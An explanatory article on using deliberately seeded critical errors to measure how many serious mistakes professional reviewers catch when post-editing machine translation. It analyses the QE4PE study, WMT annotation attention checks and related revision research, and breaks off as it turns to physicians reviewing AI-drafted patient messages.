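# Seeded critical errors as a test of how thoroughly human reviewers check machine translation

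## What a seeded-error test measures

A seeded-error test measures how thoroughly people check machine-translated text. A tester puts a few serious mistakes into the translation, such as a dropped "not" or a pair of swapped digits, and records where they are. Reviewers then review the text as usual, and the tester counts how many of the planted mistakes they corrected.

Machine translation is translation by software such as Google Translate, DeepL, or a general-purpose chatbot. Because the output still contains errors, many organizations have a person go over it. In post-editing, that person compares the machine's translation with the source text and corrects it by hand, usually one segment (roughly a sentence) at a time. In revision, an older practice, a second person corrects a translator's draft before the client receives it. A reviewer is anyone who does either job or who only marks errors.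 Some reviewers also use quality estimation, software that predicts how good a translation is without a human translation to compare it with. Some of these programs score whole segments, while others pick out single words that may be wrong, which an editing tool can highlight.

### Where human review is required

US law requires human review of some machine translations in health care. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination in health programs, and the regulations under it cover patients who speak little English. One of these regulations, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR, as of 20 July 2026), requires a hospital or state health department that uses machine translation to have a qualified human translator review the result if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access, if accuracy is essential, or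 if the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

The HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule, explained its limits in a letter to health organizations, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024). A paramedic with no other help may use unreviewed machine translation in an emergency, but a qualified translator must check it as soon as practicable afterwards. Low-stakes text needs no review, though patients should be warned that it may contain errors. A federal court struck down parts of the rule in October 2025. HHS (2026) said those parts had widened the definition of sex discrimination, and the translation clause was still in the regulations the following month.

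Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025) reports that the Justice Department was recommending AI and machine translation to agencies, even though the government's own guide to translation technology advises keeping a human translator involved. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* points out that this recommendation does not change the duties of hospitals and other recipients of federal money.

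Translation companies also work to voluntary international standards. ISO 18587 (ISO, 2017) sets requirements for full human post-editing and for post-editors' competence. The German standards institute, DIN (2026), opened a draft replacement for public comment until 11 November 2026. The draft widens the subject from machine translation to "non-human translation output", and its table of contents lists a revision step after post-editing and new annexes on generative AI and automatic quality estimation. ISO 17100, which covers translation in general, requires a second translator to revise the first one's work.

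These rules mostly concern who does the checking. The US regulation requires a qualified reviewer but sets no level of accuracy that the review must reach. Van Rensburg (2017), in *Developing assessment instruments*, a study of how to grade revisers, similarly complained that ISO 17100 and its European predecessor require revision but give no guidance on assessing it. The 19 translation professionals whom Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* tended to favor using translation tools, provided that a person trained for the task and the subject was there to catch the errors. How many errors such a person catches has to be measured, and most organizations that rely on review have no figure for it.

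### Critical, seeded and native errors

A critical error changes the meaning in a way that could mislead or harm a reader. Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, say typical cases are mistranslations that invert a sentence's intent, distort its facts or add a social bias. Such an error can look trivial. Van Rensburg describes a multiple-choice test translated from Afrikaans into English. One question asked for a period, and the answers were ranges of years such as "2004–2006". The translator rendered the dash as "and", which turned each range into two separate years, and the reviser missed it. Only 24.5% of the English-speaking students answered the question correctly, compared with 48.6% of the Afrikaans-speaking students. The two groups may have differed in other ways too, but the gap is large enough to make the translation a likely cause.

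A seeded error is one that a tester adds to a translation on purpose. For *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 critical errors in texts that professional post-editors then corrected. In one case, they deleted *geen* ("no") from the Dutch translation of an English sentence that began "No significant differences were found", leaving a fluent sentence that reported significant differences.

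A native error is one the translation system made itself. In the same material, someone wrote in English that other people could not know "if I'm actually ready yet". The system translated this as *se sono ancora pronta*, which means "if I'm still ready". "Critical" describes an error's effect on the reader, while "seeded" and "native" describe its origin, so a native error can be as critical as a seeded one.

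### What the usual measures leave out

Researchers who study post-editing generally record how long it takes, how much the editor types or changes, and how good the result is. These measures are useful, but none of them shows whether serious mistakes remain.

The time an editor spends is the weakest guide to how thoroughly they check a translation. An editor can spend ten minutes on a paragraph's terminology and still overlook a missing negation, while a quick editor who checks every number and every "not" may miss very little. Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between how fast their translators worked and how much they improved the quality of the translation.

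The amount of editing is also misleading, because the size of a correction has little to do with its importance. Putting *geen* back takes five keystrokes, including the space, while smoothing an awkward but accurate sentence can take fifty. Reviewers also change a good deal that was already fine, so a high edit count can come from thorough checking or from unnecessary changes. Van Rensburg had 30 revisers work on the same translation of a history exam and analyzed half of it (259 words). On average, each reviser made 11.2 necessary changes and 5.4 unnecessary ones, and introduced 2.7 new errors. The nine best revisions contained more unnecessary changes than the nine worst, 5.9 against 4.4.

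An average quality score looks more promising, since a critical error ought to cost a segment dearly. The trouble is dilution. Take a text of 325 segments, each scored from 0 to 100, with 13 critical errors in 13 different segments. (The first two numbers match QE4PE.) Assume that each error costs its segment 50 points. A reviewer who misses every one of them then lowers the mean by

13 × 50 / 325 = 2 points.

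If a perfect reviewer's text averages 90, the text of a reviewer who caught none of the 13 seeded errors averages 88. Doubling the penalty, so that each error removes a segment's entire score, widens the gap to only 4 points. Under the original penalty, the second reviewer can also close the gap by improving the style of 130 other segments by 5 points each, which adds back the 650 points lost to the errors. The two texts then have the same mean, although one still contains 13 statements that could mislead someone. A median would reflect the errors even less, because they affect only 4% of the segments.

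In practice the score is weaker still. Grading is expensive, so graders often see only a sample. The graders in QE4PE scored a random 148 of the 325 segments, which would include about six of the 13 errors on average. Graders can also miss errors. A grader who overlooks the missing *geen* will give a fluent, false sentence a high mark, and the score will not show that the reviewer missed the error too. Automatic scoring does not solve this. Chopra and colleagues describe the common metrics, including BLEU and COMET, as coarse measures that fail to capture distortions of meaning. Sarti and colleagues likewise concluded that the gains they saw in correcting planted errors were too narrow for their segment-level scores to detect.

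### Counting against a known total

None of these measures includes the total number of critical errors, so they can't be used to calculate the share a reviewer missed.

For native errors that number is hard to get. Van Rensburg listed the errors in her draft translation, discussed the list with two language experts, and went through four rounds of analysis and correction before settling on a final version. That was a great deal of work for 259 words. Measured against the list, the average reviser corrected 1.7 major accuracy errors and overlooked 2.3, so more than half remained. These figures leave out any error that Van Rensburg and both experts missed.

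Seeding avoids this problem by fixing the total in advance. The tester knows the original text, the altered text, and what a correction would look like. If ten reviewers each see the same 13 errors, there are 130 chances to catch one. If they make 78 corrections, the detection rate is 78/130, or 60%. Each reviewer's results are also worth keeping, because the same rate can describe situations that a manager would handle very differently. A rate of 60% could mean that every reviewer caught about eight of the errors, or that six reviewers caught all 13 and the other four caught none.

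Seeding errors has a well-known precedent in software testing. In the early 1970s Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed planting known bugs in a program before testing it. The share of planted bugs that testers found would suggest what share of the program's own bugs they had found, and so how many were left. Translation researchers later developed a similar method for grading revisers. Van Rensburg recounts that Peter Arthern's 1983 formula added up the major errors in a revised text, half the minor ones and a third of the unnecessary changes. A low total could reflect either a good revision or a good draft. In a 2012 study, Robert avoided this problem by altering draft translations so that each contained a specific number of errors. Her first formula divided the number of necessary corrections by the number of errors in the draft. Her second subtracted any new errors the reviser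 had introduced from the corrections before dividing. With 20 errors in the draft, a reviser who fixed 14 and introduced 2 would score 0.70 on the first formula and 0.60 on the second.

A detection rate measures how often reviewers caught the errors the tester planted, in that text and under those working conditions. Applying it to the machine's own errors assumes that reviewers catch both kinds equally often.

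### Why a reviewer misses an error

Missed errors are easier to count than to explain. The simplest explanation is that the reviewer did not check the translation against the source. Modern machine translation reads smoothly, so it is tempting to read the translation alone and glance at the source only when something sounds odd. The Dutch sentence without *geen* sounds natural. Its error is source-dependent, meaning that a reviewer can find it only by comparing the two texts, however good their Dutch is.

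Other reviewers check the translation but cannot tell that it contains an error. This can happen with acronyms, because only some of them change between languages. The World Health Organization, for example, is WHO in English and OMS in Italian. An editor who finds an unfamiliar acronym in a medical abstract, and sees that it differs from the English, may reasonably take it for the established Italian form when it is corrupted.

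Reviewers may also see or suspect an error and leave it for professional reasons. Van Rensburg quotes a standard principle of revision from Brian Mossop, which advises against making a change when in doubt about it. This is sound advice because revisers introduce many errors, but a reviewer with a real suspicion and nobody to ask may then let the text stand.

The remedies have little in common. More time, or highlights on doubtful words, might help reviewers who are not comparing the texts. Those who lack the knowledge need a glossary or a colleague from the field, and those who hold back need a way to flag a doubt without having to settle it. A detection rate does not show which remedy reviewers need, and their years of experience are not much help either. Van Rensburg found no significant correlation between experience, in translation or in revision, and the number of errors overlooked.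 This is some evidence that misses do not come mainly from inexperience, but a test with 30 revisers and half an exam paper could have detected only a fairly strong effect, and an experienced translator may still not know biochemistry.

Further evidence can help explain why a reviewer missed an error. The editing tool in QE4PE logged every keystroke and when a translator entered and left each segment's text box. An unopened segment suggests that the reviewer didn't look at it, although they could have read it without clicking on it. A tester can also show the reviewer the missed segment beside its source afterwards and ask whether anything is wrong. A reviewer who spots the error at once already had the knowledge to catch it. The type of error can help too. Anyone who compares two numbers can see that their digits differ, so a reviewer who leaves swapped digits in place probably never compared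 them.

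## A worked case: thirteen seeded errors and 24 professional post-editors

Sarti and colleagues ran QE4PE (Quality Estimation for Post-Editing) mainly to learn whether highlighting doubtful words helps professional post-editors work faster or better. They added the 13 seeded errors to check how thoroughly the post-editors worked. Because they published the results for each error, we can break down the detection rates by error.

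### How the study worked

The English source texts were biomedical abstracts and posts from Reddit and Mastodon, taken from the 2023 edition of WMT, an annual machine-translation competition. Sarti and colleagues translated 3,672 documents into Italian and Dutch with NLLB 3.3B, an open model from Meta that covers 200 languages. They wanted a system that was good enough to stand in for commercial ones and let them measure its uncertainty about each word. They then kept only documents of four to ten segments whose translations XCOMET, a quality-estimation program, rated as decent but imperfect in both languages. That left 351 documents, from which they picked 64 by hand.

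The researchers put the same 13 critical errors into the Italian and Dutch translations for the main editing task. The errors were in 12 of the 325 segments and 11 of the 51 documents, so an editor could work through most of the material without encountering one.

The study had five stages:

1. Three professionals per language post-edited the main-task texts in whatever tool they preferred. Their edits served to produce one of the sets of highlights, and they took no further part.
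2. In a pretask, 12 other editors per language corrected six short documents in the study's own editing tool. All of them saw the same type of highlight. Their speed on these documents determined who counted as a faster, average or slower editor, with four people in each group.
3. In the main task, over the next two weeks, these 24 core editors corrected the 51 documents, about 6,800 English words in all.
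4. In a post-task, the core editors corrected eight more documents, this time without any highlights. One Italian editor did not complete this stage, according to the project's notes, *QE4PE Post-task*, but it contained no seeded errors, so the gap does not affect the detection rates.
5. Six new translators per language graded a sample of the original and edited translations, marking errors and giving each segment a score from 0 to 100.

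Forty-two freelance translators took part, all working into their native language. Fourteen of the 24 core editors had more than ten years of experience as translators.

For the main task, each core editor was randomly assigned to one of four conditions, with the restriction that every condition had one faster, one average and one slower editor in each language. Each condition therefore had six editors, three for Italian and three for Dutch.

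One group saw the translation without highlights. The *oracle* group saw highlights on words that at least two of the three professionals from the first stage had changed. Researchers use "oracle" for a source of near-ideal answers, and Sarti and colleagues treated this condition as the best that highlighting software could achieve. The *supervised* group saw highlights from XCOMET, a model trained on translations in which people had marked the errors.

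The *unsupervised* group saw highlights based on NLLB's uncertainty. Sarti and colleagues ran the model ten times, each time with random parts of its network switched off, and highlighted the words whose probability varied most between runs. The method requires only access to the translation model, not examples of human corrections.

Each of the three kinds of highlight used two strengths, one for minor problems and one for major ones, and covered between 12% and 20% of the characters, depending on the method and the language. The editors did not know which method had produced their highlights. The editing tool showed the source and the translation side by side, and a highlight disappeared once the editor changed the word under it. The researchers wanted a tool that was equally unfamiliar to everyone, so it had no glossary, translation memory or spellchecker, and editors had to look elsewhere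 to check a medical term.

### The errors and who caught them

Sarti and colleagues print three of the seeded errors in full. One is the Dutch sentence that is missing *geen*. Another is in a post about the video game *The Last of Us*. The machine had correctly left the title in English, and the researchers replaced it with *L'ultimo di noi*, a word-for-word Italian version. The third is in a medical abstract that names the enzyme alkaline phosphatase as the exception to a finding. The altered Italian text has *chinasi proteica*, or protein kinase, a different kind of enzyme.

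The article lists the other ten errors by type. Four are corrupted acronyms, two of them in the same segment. The rest are a wrong number, a pair of swapped numbers, a verb with its meaning reversed, a wrong name, a name translated literally, and an addition (content that is not in the source).

To score the test, the researchers checked every edited text by hand and reported the percentage of editors who had edited each error. Each condition had six editors, so 83% means five editors and 17% means one. The table below gives the counts, from the most often caught error to the least, and shows the languages in which the oracle and supervised methods highlighted each error. The unsupervised method highlighted all 13 errors in both languages.

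| Seeded error | Oracle highlight | Supervised highlight | No highlights | Oracle | Unsupervised | Supervised | All editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title translated literally | Both | Both | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 23 of 24 |
| Addition | Dutch | Neither | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 20 of 24 |
| Wrong number | Dutch | Both | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 19 of 24 |
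| Verb meaning reversed | Both | Both | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 18 of 24 |
| Wrong name | Both | Both | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 17 of 24 |
| Wrong term (the enzyme) | Dutch | Dutch | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 17 of 24 |
| Name translated literally | Both | Both | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 15 of 24 |
| Negation removed | Italian | Both | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 10 of 24 |
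| Numbers swapped | Dutch | Dutch | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 10 of 24 |
| Two acronyms in one segment | One in Dutch, the other in neither | One in Italian, the other in neither | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 16 of 48 |
| Acronym, same document as the pair | Dutch | Italian | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 24 |
| Acronym, another document | Dutch | Neither | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 24 |
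| Total | | | 34 of 78 | 49 of 78 | 47 of 78 | 47 of 78 | 177 of 312 |

The error that editors caught most often, the game title *L'ultimo di noi*, is arguably the least harmful. It might puzzle an Italian reader but would not mislead them about medicine. It also looks odd to anyone who knows the game, even without the English text. The missing negation is easier to overlook, and 14 of the 24 editors left it uncorrected.

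Detection rates also differed widely between similar errors. Nineteen editors caught the wrong number, but only ten caught the swapped numbers, although both require the same simple comparison with the source. Whether an editor catches an error may depend as much on the surrounding sentence, or on when the editor reaches it, as on the type of error. The study cannot separate these influences because it had only one or two examples of most types.

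### The totals

Each condition had six editors and thirteen seeded errors, which made 78 chances to catch an error. Editors without highlights caught 34 (44%). The oracle group caught 49 (63%), and the unsupervised and supervised groups caught 47 each (60%). Across all four conditions, the 24 professional editors left 135 of 312 serious errors (43%) in place while comparing the translation with its source.

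Sarti and colleagues describe the gain from highlights as 16–20% more critical errors edited. That figure is a difference in percentage points, for example between 44% and 60%. In relative terms, the groups with highlights caught 38% to 44% more critical errors than the group without. Imminent's *Can Word-level Quality Estimation Inform and Improve Machine Translation Post-editing?*, an earlier account from the research center that funded the project, gave a preliminary range of 16–25% and described editors with highlights as that much more likely to correct the errors. If that range is also in percentage points, the final results are at its lower end.

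Each group had only six editors, so although the groups were balanced by speed, one could by chance have contained several careful editors or several careless ones. Inexperience does not explain the low total in the group without highlights. Five of its six editors had translated for more than ten years, compared with two of six in each of the oracle and unsupervised groups.

The article does not include the number of seeded errors each editor caught, but the researchers released the edited texts and keystroke logs, so anyone can work it out.

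### How much the acronyms matter

Most of the difference between the groups comes from a few errors. Four of the 13 errors were corrupted acronyms. Each group had 24 chances to catch one of these and 54 chances to catch one of the other nine errors.

| | No highlights | Oracle | Unsupervised | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms (24 chances) | 1 (4%) | 11 (46%) | 9 (38%) | 7 (29%) |
| Other errors (54 chances) | 33 (61%) | 38 (70%) | 38 (70%) | 40 (74%) |
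| All errors (78 chances) | 34 (44%) | 49 (63%) | 47 (60%) | 47 (60%) |

Editors without highlights caught almost none of the acronym errors but 61% of the others. Their overall rate of 44% describes neither kind of error well, because it is an average weighted by how many of each kind the researchers chose to plant.

The acronyms also account for much of the apparent benefit of highlights. The oracle group made 15 more catches than the group without highlights, and ten of those were acronyms. The unsupervised and supervised groups each made 13 more catches than the group without highlights, including eight acronyms for the unsupervised group and six for the supervised group.

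A different mix of errors would have produced different results from the same editors. If *w* is the share of acronyms in the test, the overall detection rate is

*w* × (rate for acronyms) + (1 − *w*) × (rate for other errors).

In QE4PE, *w*, the share of seeded errors that were acronyms, was 4/13, or about 31%. A different share would have changed the results, even if editors had caught each kind of error at the same rate. With no acronyms, the group without highlights would have scored 61%, and the other groups between 70% (oracle) and 74% (supervised). If half the errors had been acronyms, the group without highlights would have scored 33%, and the other groups between 52% (supervised) and 58% (oracle). The apparent benefit of oracle highlights would have been 9 points with no acronyms and 25 points with half.

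Three of the four acronym errors were in the same document, and two of those were in the same segment, so the four are not independent pieces of evidence. An editor who notices one wrong acronym has good reason to check the others nearby, so noticing one error could lead to two or three catches. The segment with two acronym errors accounted for seven of the oracle group's 15 extra catches. Without the document that contains it, the detection rates would be 57% with no highlights, 67% with oracle highlights, 65% with unsupervised highlights and 70% with supervised highlights. Detection would still be higher with highlights, but by 8 to 13 percentage points rather than 17 to 19.

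It is less clear why the acronyms were so hard. Editors may not have checked them, or may not have known enough to spot the errors. Editors in the unsupervised group had a highlight on every acronym and still left 15 of 24 uncorrected. They missed only 16 of 54 on the other nine errors, which were also highlighted throughout. If inattention were the only cause, the highlights should have brought the miss rate for acronyms closer to the rate for the other errors. The result fits better with editors who looked at the acronym and could not tell that it was wrong, although some may have learned to ignore the highlights by then.

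### Where highlights do not explain the catches

Groups with more of the seeded errors highlighted did not catch more of them. The unsupervised method highlighted the errors in all 26 cases (13 errors in two languages), while the oracle and supervised methods each did so in 16. (The article gives the oracle total as 65%, which would be 17 cases, but its entries for the individual errors add up to 16.) The three groups' totals for errors caught were almost the same, at 47, 49 and 47. The results therefore cannot be fully explained by highlights directing an editor's attention to an error, which the editor then corrects.

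The oracle highlights came from edits made by three professionals in the first stage. Sarti and colleagues planted the errors before producing any highlights, which implies that these professionals also edited text containing them. In each of the ten cases without an oracle highlight, at least two of the three had left the wrong words unchanged. They used their preferred tools, so the bare editing interface cannot be the only reason that people missed errors in this study.

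The results for the two acronyms in one segment are hard to explain simply. Both the oracle and the supervised method left one of them unhighlighted in both languages, yet both groups did better on the pair than the editors without highlights, who caught none. The published results combine the two acronyms, so they do not show how often editors caught the unhighlighted one. The supervised group's three catches could all have been of the acronym that its Italian editors saw highlighted. In the oracle group, only the three Dutch editors saw a highlight, on one of the two acronyms, so it accounts for at most three of the group's seven catches. Oracle editors therefore corrected an unhighlighted acronym at least four times.

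A highlight elsewhere in the segment may have prompted those editors to read the whole segment more carefully. Highlights might also make people more willing to change things in general, since the Italian editors who had them edited more than twice as much text as those who did not. Or the oracle group may have happened to include people who knew the acronyms.

The addition suggests the opposite. All six editors without highlights caught it, but only three of the six editors who saw the supervised method's highlights did. The method had not highlighted it in either language. On the six errors that the method highlighted in both languages, its group made 28 of 36 possible catches, while the group without highlights made 22. Both results are consistent with editors paying more attention to highlighted words and less to the rest. A drop of three catches on a single error is weak evidence, but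 there is a practical risk that editors who trust the highlights will take their absence as a sign that the text is fine.

In every condition, half or fewer of the editors caught the missing negation. The unsupervised and supervised methods both highlighted it in both languages, and editors in those two groups caught it five times out of 12, compared with three times out of six for editors without highlights. One possible reason is that software cannot highlight a missing word. In the Dutch sentence, the highlight has to fall on a neighboring word such as *significante*, which correctly translates "significant". An editor who checks that word against the English will find nothing wrong with it and may not notice that "no" is missing.

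### What the editors thought of the highlights

After the main task, the 18 editors who had worked with highlights rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Fourteen disagreed (1 or 2) that the highlights had helped them identify errors they would otherwise have missed, one answered 3, and three answered 4. The three who agreed were the slower Italian editors in the oracle, unsupervised and supervised groups. Twelve of the 18 disagreed that highlights had influenced their editing choices, and one agreed.

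Their comments were mostly negative as well. Several described the highlights as a distraction, and some said that after noticing errors without a highlight they had started "disregarding the highlights to focus on checking each sentence". One editor who worked with oracle highlights said that highlights made the work faster and easier. The editors rated the unsupervised highlights somewhat more useful than the others, as Imminent also noted, but the average was only 2.7 out of 5. XCOMET's highlights and the oracle highlights, which came from the work of fellow professionals, each averaged 2.0.

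The editing data help explain these complaints. Depending on the method and language, editors left between 63% and 80% of the highlighted characters unchanged. These figures are high partly because they count characters, and an editor may change only the ending of a highlighted word, but the editors still saw no reason to change most of the highlighted text.

The editors' impressions of their speed matched the logs. Most did not think that highlights had made them more productive, and Sarti and colleagues found that no type of highlight made editors consistently faster. Compared with their own speed without highlights, two-thirds of the editors who had used them were slower on the biomedical texts, by up to a factor of two, and two-thirds were faster on the social media posts, by up to a factor of three.

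The editors' impressions about errors disagree with the counts. To respond to the statement about missed errors, editors had to judge what they would have overlooked under other conditions, which they could hardly know. On average, editors caught 7.9 of the 13 seeded errors with highlights and 5.7 without them. A difference of about two errors in 325 segments would also be easy to overlook among hundreds of other corrections.

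The editors may also have been right, because the comparison is between different people, and six other editors without highlights might have caught more than 34 errors. Everyone worked without highlights in the post-task, so a second set of seeded errors in its eight documents would have helped to show whether the editors who had done well with highlights were more thorough to begin with.

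## How often reviewers catch seeded errors in other settings

The 44% detection rate for QE4PE's editors working without highlights comes from six people and one set of texts. Other researchers have also given people work containing known errors, including annotators who grade machine translation, physicians who check AI-drafted messages to patients, and referees who review papers for medical journals. These tasks differ too much from post-editing to confirm or refute the QE4PE figure, but the studies show that it is not unusual for trained reviewers to miss so many errors. They also show how much a detection rate depends on what the tester counts as a catch.

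### Random words in translation evaluation

WMT, the competition that supplied QE4PE's source texts, ranks translation systems partly by having people judge their output. For several years its main method was Direct Assessment, in which a person gives each translation a score from 0 to 100. Many of the judges were anonymous crowd workers, so the organizers needed a way to detect people who clicked at random. They used "bad reference" items, which Yvette Graham and colleagues had developed. In each batch of 100 items, ten were damaged copies of other translations in the batch, made by a program that replaced a phrase with an unrelated one. The worker scored each copy and its original at different points in the batch. If a worker's scores for the damaged copies were not significantly lower, the organizers discarded that worker's ratings.

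This is an attention check, so it shows whether a worker passes or fails rather than giving a detection rate. A worker could miss two of the ten damaged translations and still pass if the scores for the other eight were clearly lower. A low score also does not show where the worker thought the fault was.

Later studies asked annotators to mark errors, so the errors could be counted. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) tested a method (ESA) in which annotators mark each error as minor or major and then score the segment from 0 to 100. They compared it with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an older and more expensive method in which specialists also sort each error into a category. Instead of asking annotators for an overall score, MQM uses a formula that deducts five points for each major error and one for each minor error.

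Both groups worked on the same English-to-German translations from WMT's 2023 competition. The researchers replaced part of the translation with random words in randomly chosen documents. In their example, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" becomes "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". Each annotator saw both the damaged and original versions of a document within the same 100 segments.

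In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) repeated the exercise with a version of ESA in which software marks likely errors and annotators then correct the marks. Each set of 100 segments contained 12 checks. The table shows how annotators responded to the damaged text under each method.

| Response to the damaged version | ESA | MQM | ESA with AI marks |
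|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator marked the random words | 56% | 76% | 71% |
| Annotator marked more errors than in the original | 54% | 70% | 61% |
| Score was lower than for the original | 86% | 78% | 76% |

ESA annotators left random words unmarked in 44% of cases, although these should be about the easiest errors to find, since nobody needs the source text to see that "squirrels tense" is wrong. Many of these annotators had evidently noticed something, because the average score fell from 79.5 to 52.6. ESA lets annotators lower the score without marking anything, and those in a hurry may do so. Under MQM the score depends entirely on the marks, so the first and last figures stay close together.

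The 86% is probably too high as a measure of noticing. People rarely give the same text the same score twice. When Kocmi and colleagues had annotators redo their ESA work two months later, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.40. An annotator who missed the random words could therefore have given the original a higher score by chance. Suppose that happened 40% of the time among those who missed them, and that everyone who noticed them lowered the score. The share who noticed would then be

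(0.86 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.77, or 77%.

The 40% is only an assumption, but some correction of this kind is necessary whenever a tester infers detection from a score.

The 56%, on the other hand, is probably too low, because annotators who habitually mark few errors will see some seeded errors without marking them. In this study, one ESA group averaged 0.45 marks per segment, another 1.00, and the MQM group 0.53, while the annotators in WMT's original MQM campaign averaged 3.37 on the same translations. The ESA annotators' marks covered only 29% of the errors from the original campaign, and the new MQM group's covered 32%.

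The gap between 56% and 76% could be due to the annotators rather than the MQM method. The MQM annotators were professionals with experience of the method, whereas the ESA annotators were translators or bilingual speakers. Kocmi and colleagues used different people for each method to keep habits from one from carrying over to the other, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the people.

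ESA annotators made about one more mark, on average, in the damaged version than in the original, although they marked the random words only 56% of the time. Some may have split the nonsense into several marks. Others may have read the segment more critically and found errors they had missed in the original, or raised false alarms. The published averages don't show which of these happened, but a glaring error does seem to affect how people treat the text around it, which matters for anyone planning to seed errors.

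### When software has already marked the errors

The AI-assisted study resembles the highlight conditions in QE4PE, but its participants marked errors instead of correcting them. The 21 annotators were professional translators and native German speakers. The AI, a GPT-4-based program called GEMBA, marked about 1.5 errors per segment. For the attention checks, the researchers kept GEMBA's marks on the rest of the translation but left the random words unmarked, so that an annotator who only went over the AI's suggestions would miss them.

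Annotators marked the random words in 71% of these checks, compared with 56% in the study without AI marks. This mildly eases the concern, raised by the unhighlighted addition in QE4PE, that people stop reading wherever the software marks nothing. But random words are easier to notice than a fluent error. A reviewer who would stop at "squirrels" might still overlook a missing "not" in an unmarked sentence. The two ESA studies also used different people, which could account for the whole difference.

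Zouhar and colleagues report overall pass rates on the checks of 65% for ESA and 69% for the AI-assisted version. These figures match the averages of the three rows in the table, but averaging hides a mixed result. With AI marks, annotators marked the fault more often but lowered the score less often.

In most segments where the AI marked nothing, annotators added nothing, and the researchers took this as confirmation that the AI finds nearly all the errors. They may be right, but the annotators may also have trusted segments that looked clean. Annotators left random words unmarked in 29% of the checks, so the absence of added marks is weak evidence that a segment has no errors. The researchers suggest skipping segments where the AI marks nothing, to save up to 24% of the annotation budget. This seems reasonable for ranking translation systems, since the ranking barely changed. In a hospital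 leaflet, however, skipping those segments would leave in place any fluent critical error that the software missed.

The checks also affected the work that followed. Annotators accepted 84% of the AI's suggested marks in the document just before a check and 73% in the document just after it. The researchers describe this as a slight loss of trust, which is the natural reading, because an annotator who has just seen the software miss obvious nonsense has good reason to doubt its other marks. The effect may not last long. Annotators made about as many changes to the AI's marks at the end of the task as at the beginning, which would be surprising if every check had permanently lowered their trust.

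A seeded error can therefore change the behavior it is supposed to measure. Subtle errors should have less of this effect, because many reviewers never notice them and those who do can take them for the machine's own mistakes. Random words are easier to recognize as planted, and an annotator who finds a dozen of them in 100 segments is likely to guess that someone is checking.

### Checks in recent WMT campaigns

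In 2025 the WMT organizers dropped attention checks from their human evaluation because the checks took up annotation time and had proved unreliable. Instead, all annotators for a given language completed the same control task, and two people annotated every segment. This is a good way to find annotators who are unusually harsh or erratic, but it is less useful for measuring thoroughness, because two annotators who both overlook a verb with its meaning reversed will still agree with each other.

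Attention checks returned in 2026, when WMT moved its human evaluation to Pearmut, an annotation tool that supports them (WMT, 2026). In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) explain that a researcher can require an annotator to give a translation a particular score, mark a particular error, or score a translation above a deliberately bad version. The tool can use these conditions in a tutorial, where the annotator cannot continue until meeting them, or in an attention check, where it records a pass or failure without telling the annotator. At the end, annotators who passed enough checks receive an "accept" code and the others a "reject" code.

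The share of checks that annotators pass depends heavily on the rule for passing. In the 2024 ESA data, the same annotators would have passed 86% of the checks under a rule based on the score and 56% under a rule based on the mark.

The 2026 campaign had 383 annotators and 102,060 annotated items, excluding tutorial and attention-check items, according to *In the Blind* (2026), a study of machine-made reference translations that reanalyzes the campaign's results. Pass rates from a group that large would be useful, but they would need careful interpretation because WMT has also changed what annotators see.

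In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) study a new format that shows several translations of the same source text side by side. They argue that finding a mistake in one translation helps people find mistakes in the others. Professional translators annotated English-to-Japanese translations by nine machine systems and one human translator, seeing one, two, three or four at a time. With three on the screen, the average time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and annotators agreed with one another somewhat more.

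However, the reviewers marked fewer errors when they saw several translations at once, averaging between 1.3 and 1.6 per segment, compared with 1.9 when they saw one at a time. They may have missed real errors, or raised fewer false alarms because they could see that an odd phrasing was one of several acceptable choices. Seeded errors could settle the question, since the tester would know which marks were right.

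Attention checks are also easier when translations are shown side by side. A phrase like "squirrels tense" stands out even more when the neighboring translations have "again yesterday" in its place. A post-editor usually has only the source to compare a translation against.

In a small experiment reported in *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi had an AI model write three translations of each text, each with more errors than the one before. Ten bilingual speakers scored them, and the average scores were 95, 69 and 33, so as a group they recognized the difference in quality. They marked an average of 0.5, 3.4 and 6.5 errors per item, but without a list of the errors in each translation, we can't tell what share they missed.

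### Revision of human translation

Revision is the closest of these tasks to post-editing. Van Rensburg's revisers caught about 43% of the major accuracy errors in their draft, almost the same as the 44% in QE4PE. The match is probably a coincidence, since her errors occurred naturally rather than being seeded, and there were only about four of them. Still, her result shows that revisers can also miss more than half of the serious errors in a human translation, without using QE4PE's editing tool.

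### Physicians checking AI-drafted messages

Many US health systems now use AI to draft replies to the growing number of messages patients send their doctors through online portals. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care*, tested how well physicians check these drafts. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-generated replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the replies contained a serious error.

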